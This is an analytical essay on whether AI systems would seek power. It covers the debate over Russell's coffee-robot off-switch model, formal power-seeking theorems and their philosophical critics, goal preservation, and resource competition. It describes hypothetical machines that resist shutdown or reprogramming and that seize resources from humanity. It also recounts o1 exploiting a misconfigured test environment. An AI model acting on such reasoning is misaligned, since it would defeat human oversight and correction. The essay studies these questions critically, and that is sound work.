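*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook argument that LeCun and Zador's article about the Terminator led to. In it, Russell reduced the coffee example to a small mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

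Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability $p$. The robot's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Nothing in the model represents hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor plan in the real world, because they would retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability $q$, pressing the button gives an expected reward of $1-q$, which is better only if $p$ is greater than $q$. He added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to stop would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the model, and that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Russell's model proves that dangerous behaviour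 doesn't require emotions, but Zador's objection is about how often a real robot would be in a situation like the one in the model, which the model can't show.

LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are intelligent enough to build a superintelligent machine but stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In the model, a safeguard could be a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, which lowers the expected reward for pressing it to $1-c$. The robot does not press the button if $c$ is greater than $p$.

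A large enough penalty solves the problem of the button, but it doesn't stop the robot from locking the human out of the room unless somebody thought of penalising that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many such exceptions to list, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, after which people can turn it off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accepts this but notes that a machine with a broader goal would have a reason to protect itself for much longer. For example, a robot asked to make sure that nobody in an office ever runs out of coffee would never finish its task.

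LeCun expected designers to correct any objective that turned out badly. His example was Facebook, his employer, which had stopped choosing what to show people by how much they clicked. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. It supports both of them, because the company made the mistake and then fixed it. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the change. A more capable machine might have a reason to resist, as a robot with the goal of fetching coffee will fetch less of it if someone changes its goal to tea.

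Neither side persuaded the other, but they disagreed less than it first seemed. LeCun granted that good objectives are hard to design, that there would be mistakes, and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He also accepted that machines could have instrumental goals, though he thought these would influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. Zador agreed that matching a machine's objectives to human values is an important and unsolved problem, but called killer robots a distraction from more serious issues.

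Russell acknowledged that Facebook had been able to reset its objective. He also limited his claim to machines that optimise a fixed, known objective, and proposed that people stop building those. He preferred machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who tried to summarise both sides, agreed with LeCun that people can control machines more directly than they can control each other, since they can design and train a machine's objective. But he couldn't rule out machines clever enough to defeat that control. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

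LeCun said that no AI system of the time was really autonomous, because developers trained it on an objective in advance and it then did its task without regard to that objective. The claim about autonomy is now out of date, since companies sell agents that make and carry out their own plans. But a trained system may indeed not pursue its training objective, and this turned out to be a problem for attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically.

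### Counting the goals that favour power

Russell's model contains only one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for behaviour that would be best for most goals.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One leads to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose later among outcomes B, C and D. Each outcome has a reward drawn independently at random from the same range of numbers, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so keeping the three options open is best in three-quarters of cases.

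The same result appears if the rewards are always 1, 2, 3 and 4 and only their order varies. Outcome A gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders, and the other action is best in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements like these. They prove that if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, the action with more options is best in at least as many rearrangements as the other, provided the agent can't reach those options another way.

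Now suppose A is shutdown, and staying on gives the agent access to 999 other outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in only one case out of 1,000. Turner and colleagues give the example of a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left means running into a ghost and ending the game. Staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so most reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state) favour it, even though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's usual score. Keeping options open isn't always harmful, however. By similar reasoning, a robot in a room with a vase tends not to smash it immediately, because it can do less with a broken vase.

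Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$R(s)$ is the reward for being in that state, and $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward the agent can collect from there on if it acts perfectly. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

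If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to any of $k$ other states and stay there has a power of

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

the average of the highest of $k$ draws. Going from one option to two raises this from 0.5 to 0.67, but going from 99 to 100 raises it by only about 0.0001. An agent with many options would therefore usually turn down another one if it cost anything noticeable. A theorem about how many goals favour power doesn't show how strongly they favour it.

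The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. The shutdown result applies to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next step gets nothing from options that open up later. The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to choose a good reward function. The theorem doesn't involve people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

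Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory from optimal agents to ones that learn. But Turner later warned against treating a reward function as the goal of a trained system. During training, reward strengthens whatever in the system produced the rewarded behaviour, but reward doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. A dog that gets a biscuit each time it sits may develop a habit of sitting without planning to get biscuits. If Turner is right, counting reward functions doesn't show which goals a trained system is likely to have, and the theorem can't be used to predict the system's behaviour without further evidence about training.

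### From useful to catastrophic

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that certain things would help most agents, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference and says that even its conclusion is too weak, because a takeover requires machines to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

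Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts a takeover has to show that machines would care so little about everything besides power that they would accept the loss of human control to gain it.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. This is only mildly reassuring, since states have fought many wars of conquest, but it shows that an agent can want power without being willing to do anything to get it.

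Thorstad then objects to Turner's way of counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, or dreams. An agent that enters can move between dreams, perhaps counting a different number of sheep in each, but can never leave. In the example with outcomes A to D, replacing A with nine dreams makes Dreamland the best choice in nine cases out of 12. Dreamland is a disguised form of shutdown, yet it is now best in the same proportion of cases, three-quarters, as keeping options open was before.

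If counting states predicts behaviour, designers can make machines safe by adding enough dreams. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much the same, then the large number of states outside shutdown isn't good evidence that machines will avoid shutdown. A defender could reply that only differences the agent cares about should count. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

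Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals are relevant to what a real agent will do. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, he thinks a superintelligent machine with reasonably good training would be unlikely to end up with goals that favour disempowering humanity, however many such goals there are.

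This is a strong objection to reasoning from numbers alone, though it assumes that training works fairly well. Developers have seen it fail on a small scale. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. As a test, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from Russell, and it answered no.

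The answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described it. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task in which nobody points out the harm and the plan develops one small step at a time.

### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, assumes for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia are random, and asks what would follow. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, whether Sia should pursue something depends not only on how useful it would be, but also on what Sia would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather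 resources or develop new technology would delay the delivery.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could obtain resources so easily that it would always be worth doing. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small for Sia is already assuming something about her desires. He is right that downsides depend on desires, but some, such as the energy and time a plan uses, matter for a wide range of goals, and a more capable machine could plausibly reduce them.

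Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what is likely, so this proof alone doesn't refute it. He therefore gives Sia random desires and checks whether she is more likely to choose some actions than if she picked at random. He finds that she is biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later.

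A simple case shows how the bias against chance arises. Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. Suppose that how much she wants each outcome is an independent random number from 0 to 1. The value of the coin toss is the average of two such numbers, so it is less often very high. If $M$ is that average, the probability that it beats both of the certain outcomes is

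$$\mathbb{E}[M^2] = \frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{7}{24},$$

or about 29%. Each certain outcome is best about 35% of the time, although all three would have had a one-third chance if Sia had chosen at random.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Having more choices later may coincide with some of these in a particular case, but it isn't the same thing. The biases he does find can also conflict. In an online draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told a reader that an action that leads to more choices can also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger in the reader's example. He concludes that the biases may be a reason to worry about superintelligence but don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

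The weakest part of Gallow's argument is how he draws Sia's desires, because he assumes that how much she likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another. Real goals rarely work like that. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. When preferences are regular in this way, a general resource such as energy can help an agent get much more of what it wants. Gallow's result shows that instrumental rationality alone doesn't make an agent likely to seek resources, but it doesn't show that an agent would be unlikely to seek them if it had the more orderly goals that people would give a machine or that a machine would pick up in training.

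### What counts as more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) uses similar tools but reaches a more favourable conclusion. He measures an agent's power by what it can bring about and with what probability. He assumes that the agent maximises the expected satisfaction of its goals, and that we know nothing about those goals except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He then compares situations in four ways.

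| What the more powerful situation offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every option that the other situation offers, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| The same, with room to do better in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| Every option that the other situation offers, and more, after swapping the names of outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as not |
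| The same, with room to do better in every direction, after swapping the names of outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose it |

The first row supports the claim about survival. By doing nothing, a surviving agent can usually achieve the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival adds options without removing any. The first row also supports seeking information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes such an agent worse off. Money, energy and computing power are closer to the second row, since they can raise the chance of success at almost anything.

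Tarsney admits that the first two rows rarely apply exactly, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an agent that gathers money gives up time it could have spent on something else. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The proof uses two kinds of power that suit different agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please likes all but one of the outcomes, while one that is hard to please likes only one. The table shows the probability that each agent gets an outcome it likes with each kind of power.

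| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should rule out the outcome it dislikes, while one that is hard to please should promote its favourite. Predicting which kind of power an agent will seek therefore requires knowing how easy it is to please.

The difficulty disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney describes could do better, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, although an agent might still not seek it if doing so meant giving up a great deal or if its prospects were already good. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict very little in a world of many competitors, where even the strongest can't hope for nearly absolute power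 and trying to get it is dangerous.

This fits Bostrom's view that the case for unlimited acquisition is clearest when a system has no rivals, and it makes step 4 depend partly on step 2. But Tarsney also assumes that the agent judges its actions only by their results. He accepts that some agents might be averse to seeking power as such, but argues that if we know nothing about an agent, aversion is no more likely than attraction. Developers do know something, however, because they can try to train an aversion into the machine.

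### Whether a machine would protect its goals

LeCun's plan to correct bad objectives works only if machines let people change those objectives. Bostrom expects machines to resist, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. Gallow's results partly support him, but both writers give exceptions. Bostrom says that an agent might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises so that others can safely trade with it. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one restores her original goal. She has no reason to keep that goal, because letting it change is the best way to achieve it.

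The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* and deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a robot replaces its goal of fetching coffee with the goal of fetching tea. It did what fetching coffee required for as long as it had that goal, and after the switch it has no coffee goal to fail at. It never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time, so it isn't irrational in the way that someone who wants coffee but refuses to go and get it would be.

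The argument is most convincing when an agent's goal simply changes, and less so when the agent can see the change coming. Suppose an engineer will arrive at noon to reprogram the robot, and the coffee won't be ready until one. At eleven, the robot still wants there to be coffee at one and can predict that letting the engineer in will prevent it. Locking the door then looks like an ordinary means to a goal it has at the time. Even if no rule of rationality requires the robot to lock the door, a machine that compares plans by how much coffee they produce will choose to lock it. The timing problem is a reason to doubt that every rational agent must protect its goals, but it doesn't show that machines built to plan ahead will accept correction.

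### A default or a conditional tendency

The formal work supports something like Omohundro's default tendencies, but only for agents that choose actions by their long-term results, have goals that take a long time to achieve or have no natural end, and can gain power without giving up much that they care about. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly restricts the hypothesis to suitably strategic and intelligent agents that do suitable kinds of planning.

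Instrumental convergence is therefore better understood as a conditional tendency than as a law about intelligence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats it this way and adds that the philosophers' criticisms don't remove the safety concern but change what researchers have to show empirically. Similarly, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that one needs substantial further assumptions to conclude from the usefulness of survival that machines would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

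Some of the conditions are becoming more common. Companies want agents that can plan and work for a long time without help, because such agents are worth more. They have much less reason to want an agent that cares only about its task, and the theorems don't show that training tends to produce one.

How often training fails also matters. Suppose that 99 models out of 100 end up with goals that make them accept shutdown, and the last ends up with a goal nobody intended. If three-quarters of such unintended goals favour resistance, the overall chance that a given model resists is 0.75%, not 75%. LeCun could call this a small risk. But a company may run many thousands of copies of one model, all with the same goal, so the failure would affect every copy at once, which is closer to what worried Russell.

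Developers can lower the risk through the tasks they set as well as through training. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday on a fixed budget has little use for extra power, and none after Friday, whereas one that has to maximise a company's profits indefinitely can always use more.

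## Whether AI and humans would compete for scarce resources

The last two steps of the takeover argument are that humans need the same resources as the machines and would lose them. These steps assume that what an AI wants overlaps with what humans need, and that there is too little for both. The overlap is fairly easy to defend, because matter and energy help with almost any goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*. Critics mostly dispute that there would be a shortage.

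Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, an article by one such critic, quotes a blunt version of the assumption, that human beings "are made out of atoms which it [the AI] can use for something else". The atoms themselves would be a poor reason to kill people, because eight billion people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass. A conflict would more plausibly be over resources people need, such as farmland, fresh water, electricity and sunlight.

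### The resources in space

Schmidhuber expects machines to look for resources in space. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), he writes that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. He imagines self-copying robot factories spreading from the asteroid belt through the solar system and, within a few hundred thousand years, the galaxy. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says that AIs will go where most of the matter and energy is because they need it to build more and bigger AIs.

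He also thinks they would find people uninteresting. In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says beings pay attention mainly to others who share their goals, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Frogs, for example, are interested in other frogs. Humans are smarter than ants but haven't killed them all, and he says the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. According to the news site Teslarati, he spent hours trying to calm Elon Musk's fears with this argument, and added that people should worry about beings similar to themselves, since competition between similar beings can end in war.

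Rivals don't need to have similar goals. A farmer and a company that builds car parks have little in common, yet both may want the same field. Two machines that both want the world to contain more paperclips have nothing to fight about. People seldom think about ants, and a commenter in the forum discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* points out that they don't carefully move ants out of the way before pouring cement. Ants survive because they are tiny, breed fast and live in many places where nobody builds, advantages that orangutans and humans lack.

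The same gap appears in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which simulates how common different kinds of intelligence are in the universe. It assumes that an AI would not regard biological minds as significant competitors, because they are so rare. Even if that is true, an AI could destroy biological minds without regarding them as competitors.

Schmidhuber's forecast also supports much of the takeover argument. He expects machines to seek more resources without any obvious limit and to transform the whole solar system, including Earth. *On eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The richest nearby resource is therefore the Sun rather than the asteroid belt, and every farm on Earth depends on sunlight.

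MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 2024, answers people who think the size of the solar system will keep humans safe. He imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. If Earth has radius $R$ and lies at distance $d$ from the Sun, it receives a fraction

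$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6)^2}{4\,(1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the Sun's output. Leaving a hole in the shell for Earth would cost the machine about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. The same fraction of $170 billion, which is what Yudkowsky says the French businessman Bernard Arnault owns, is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect that he will. In the same way, a machine that cares nothing for people would do slightly better without the hole, so it wouldn't leave one.

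Yudkowsky intends this argument only as a reply to the claim that abundance makes people safe whatever goals the machines have, and it succeeds as a reply to that claim. Leaving a hole in the shell for sunlight would also not be enough to spare Earth. A commenter on the essay points out that the shell would give off the energy it captured as infrared, so Earth would receive its usual sunlight plus about as much again in heat. The planet would become uninhabitable unless someone directed that heat away.

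### A slight concern for humans

If Earth's share is so small, even very weak concern might be enough for a machine to spare it. Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* attribute this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and criticise Yudkowsky for not addressing it. One notes that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. That is more than a million times $77, although he chose the recipients.

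How much a weak concern achieves depends on its shape. Suppose a machine gives a fraction $h$ of its resources to humans and values the rest in proportion to its amount. Suppose it also places a small weight $w$ on human welfare, and that welfare grows with the logarithm of $h$, so that the first resources matter most. It then maximises

$$(1-h) + w \ln h,$$

and the best choice is $h = w$. A weight of one billionth gets humans a billionth of the Sun's output, which is more than twice what Earth receives today. But if human welfare also counts in proportion to resources, the machine maximises $(1-h) + wh$. For any $w$ below 1, the best choice is to give humans nothing, because every unit does more good, by the machine's standards, somewhere else. One commenter makes this point with money: a machine willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival will let the person die if survival costs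 two.

Others ask why the machine's small concern should be for humans in particular, when it might care as much about other species or earlier generations of AI. A commenter replies that humans would only be asking to keep something they already have. He compares them to the owner of a company that earns $77 a year. Bernard Arnault takes over the company and raises its earnings to $170 billion, and the former owner asks for the $77 as a pension. Arnault would probably agree, though the commenter accepts that a machine might not.

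Weak concern could also be for the wrong thing. A machine that slightly valued human smiles might manufacture smiles. Another commenter argues that if a trillionth of a machine's motivation could be kindness, a trillionth could just as well be cruelty. These possibilities cast doubt on whether weak concern would lead to a good future, but a machine with weak concern could still have reason to keep people alive. The argument then depends on whether training leaves some concern in place, which doesn't depend on the size of the solar system.

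### Why trade might not be enough

A machine with no concern for people might still trade with them. Economists have known since David Ricardo, in the early nineteenth century, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
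|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns, but its advantage is greater in buns. In the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania could make 15. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, which economists call a comparative advantage. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they want with less work.

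The example assumes that Sylvania's workers are alive and have somewhere to live. Suppose a person needs $10 a day for food, and a robot that can do the same work costs $4 a day to run. As long as companies can get more robots at that price, nobody will pay the person more than $4 a day for the job. Working for $4 is better than earning nothing, so both sides gain from the trade, but the person still can't afford enough food. Yudkowsky compares this to what happened to horses after cars arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

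People could also be outbid for land. Suppose a field yields $1,000 of grain a year, or $50,000 of computing if covered with solar panels. A farmer who rents the field will lose it to a higher bidder, but one who owns it can rent it out and live comfortably. If human labour were worth little, people's survival would depend on what they own and on whether machines respect their ownership.

Several commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* expect AIs to respect human claims to resources. They argue that developers will create AI within an existing legal system and that people, unlike horses, can sign contracts. They add that war usually costs more than compromise, so countries with small armies or none often live safely beside stronger ones. Another commenter replies that if AIs produced everything and people lived on dividends and taxes, the AIs would gain by jointly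 switching to a system that paid people nothing, so human safety would depend on the AIs being unable to coordinate.

The AIs would have some reason to uphold the law, since it would also protect them from each other. But a legal system can protect its members from one another without protecting outsiders. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who took land in the Americas instead of trading for its use. Law may also fail the weaker party without outright theft. A commenter asks how anyone could respect the property rights of dogs, which would sign away everything they owned at the first opportunity. People dealing with much more intelligent machines might do little better than dogs would.

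### Machines that need people

People are in a stronger position while machines depend on them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for its resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They say none applies to AI at present. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, they argue, because people supply its chips, energy and raw materials. They think a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

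They concede that this could change if machines took over the whole chain of production, from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories. They expect automation on that scale to take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and they think each step would give people a chance to intervene. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicts much faster change. He expects superintelligent systems to put their resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, as governments converted factories to military production in wartime.

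Little direct evidence supports either estimate. A wartime conversion still relies on existing mines, power stations and suppliers, and on millions of people who know how to run them. But an AI that planned ahead could cooperate with people only for as long as it needed them, and meanwhile help them build the machines that would replace them.

One of Richards and colleagues' own examples weakens their reassurance. About 370 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed off about three-quarters of all species. They use this to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win. It also shows that a species can wipe out others without competing with them, hunting them or wanting anything.

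Some critics draw a more hopeful conclusion from nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, and zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Species with different aims very often cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other, and far fewer pairs fight until one disappears. Greater capability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. These critics therefore see no reason to expect worse from AI.

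Most pairs of species coexist because they don't need the same things. Nothing people do with the open ocean, for example, requires removing the plankton. The relevant cases are those in which a powerful species found a use for a weaker one's habitat. Capability matters a great deal here because it creates new uses. Orangutans in remote forests were fairly safe from palm-oil growers until people had chainsaws, cargo ships and a world market for the oil.

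### Goals that level off

For many goals, each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before, but the argument so far is based on the assumption that more resources are always worth taking. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used this diminishing value to argue that rival groups of people should cooperate on advanced AI. If the technology makes everyone vastly richer, a group that takes everything gains little more than it would by sharing, and it risks losing an enormous gain.

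Whether competing for resources is worthwhile depends heavily on a party's goal. For example, suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources, and new technology increases the total to 1,000 units. If they share equally, each has 500 units, 1,000 times what it started with. If one party tries to take everything, it ends up with 2,000 times what it started with if it succeeds, but keeps only its original half unit if it fails.

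Suppose that a party values resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same. Measured from the starting point, sharing is worth $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.91$, taking everything is worth $\ln 2{,}000 = 7.60$, and failing is worth 0. Trying to take everything with a probability of success $p$ is therefore better than sharing only if

$$p > \frac{6.91}{7.60} \approx 0.91.$$

If value is linear, meaning every unit is worth the same, sharing brings a gain of 499.5 units and taking everything brings 999.5. Trying to take everything therefore has the higher expected gain if its chance of success is above about 50%. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of growth.

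| Total resources grow by a factor of | Odds of success needed, logarithmic value | Odds of success needed, linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% |

Abundance makes the logarithmic party steadily more cautious, but beyond a certain point it has almost no effect on the linear party. Schmidhuber's argument from the size of space is therefore much stronger for machines with logarithmic goals.

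A limited amount of resources can fulfil a satiable goal completely or almost completely, whereas more resources always help a logarithmic goal at least a little. A party that needs only 100 units has 500 after sharing, so it has no reason to try to take the rest, however likely it is to succeed. One exception is a machine that uses spare resources to become more certain of success. For example, a robot that wants exactly one cup of coffee might keep building better instruments to check that the cup is there.

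Humans and a superintelligence would probably not start as equals, though, and this changes the calculation. If the machine would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of its resources by sparing Earth, then even if it values resources linearly, attacking isn't worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is more than about one in two billion. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that a superintelligence might assign a greater chance than that to being in a simulation where its creators are testing whether it would spare them.

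Such tiny probabilities can also make an attack worthwhile. Like Russell's coffee robot, the machine has reason to disable people if it thinks they are more likely to switch it off or build a rival than to defeat its attack. When the contested resources are such a small share of the total, the threat each side sees in the other matters more than what either could take. People would be safer if they could credibly promise not to threaten the machine, or if they could make an attack harmful to it.

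### The goals that training produces

Yudkowsky doesn't expect training to produce machines that are easily satisfied. His simplest argument, in the MIRI essay, is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Similarly, some people stop working after their first million dollars, but others still become billionaires.

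Yudkowsky also argues that learning to solve hard problems makes a system tenacious. His example is o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI tested on computer security. In one challenge, the model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start the program with a command that printed the text. Training the model to answer difficult questions had also taught it to notice errors and try other approaches. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because that is part of searching well for a win.

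A commenter in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* answers with HexHex, a program that learned the board game Hex. Its developers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, and once it is sure to win, it often takes a slow route to victory. They tried penalising long routes, but this either had no effect or made the program play worse. Training therefore doesn't automatically produce a system that pushes every advantage as far as it can. But HexHex wastes moves only when doing so doesn't reduce its chance of winning, whereas a machine that aimed to capture all the Sun's energy would lose some of it through a hole in a Dyson shell.

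The o1 example shows less about how many resources an AI would seek than Yudkowsky suggests. The model persisted until it obtained one piece of text, which completed its task. Tenacity concerns how many obstacles a system will overcome to reach its goal, while satiability concerns how much it seeks in total. Companies have good reason to pay for tenacity, but not for an AI that seeks all of the Sun's energy.

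Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that a trained machine might end up with a jumble of a hundred different goals, and that at least one of them would probably always benefit from more energy. Suppose that 99 of the goals need one unit of energy each, the last can use any amount, and the machine satisfies the 99 first. If it has 1,000 units, 901 go to the last goal, and if it has a million, 999,901 do. One unlimited goal is enough to make the machine seek all the energy it can get. But the other 99 goals are still met, so people survive if one of those goals is the welfare of actual people. This kind of jumble could therefore produce either the machine that Yudkowsky fears or the one that Christiano hopes for.

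He adds that a machine with easily satisfied goals might not stay harmless, because the easiest way to achieve them could be to build a second machine to do the work, one that does not limit its effort. This is possible, but the first machine would also have a reason not to build something that might take away what little it had. Nobody has shown in general which reason would be stronger.

### Shortages before abundance

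Until machines can collect the Sun's energy in space, AI would depend on electricity, chips, land and cooling water on Earth, all of which can run short. Drexler's reasoning is also less reassuring during this period, because sharing brings a smaller gain while the total grows slowly, and the table shows that a party with logarithmic value would then accept much worse odds. But as Richards and colleagues point out, the machines would still depend on people. The most dangerous time would come if machines no longer needed human workers but could not yet get most of their resources from space.

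How soon growth would run into Earth's energy limits depends on how fast energy use rises. Humanity uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need all of that sunlight's power within about 13 years. At today's growth of about 2% a year, it would take more than 400. Either way, the damage would begin much earlier, because solar panels would displace farms and forests, or waste heat would warm the planet if the energy came from nuclear reactors. Machines could avoid this by moving their industry into space, but they would have to do so before using more of Earth became the cheapest way to expand.

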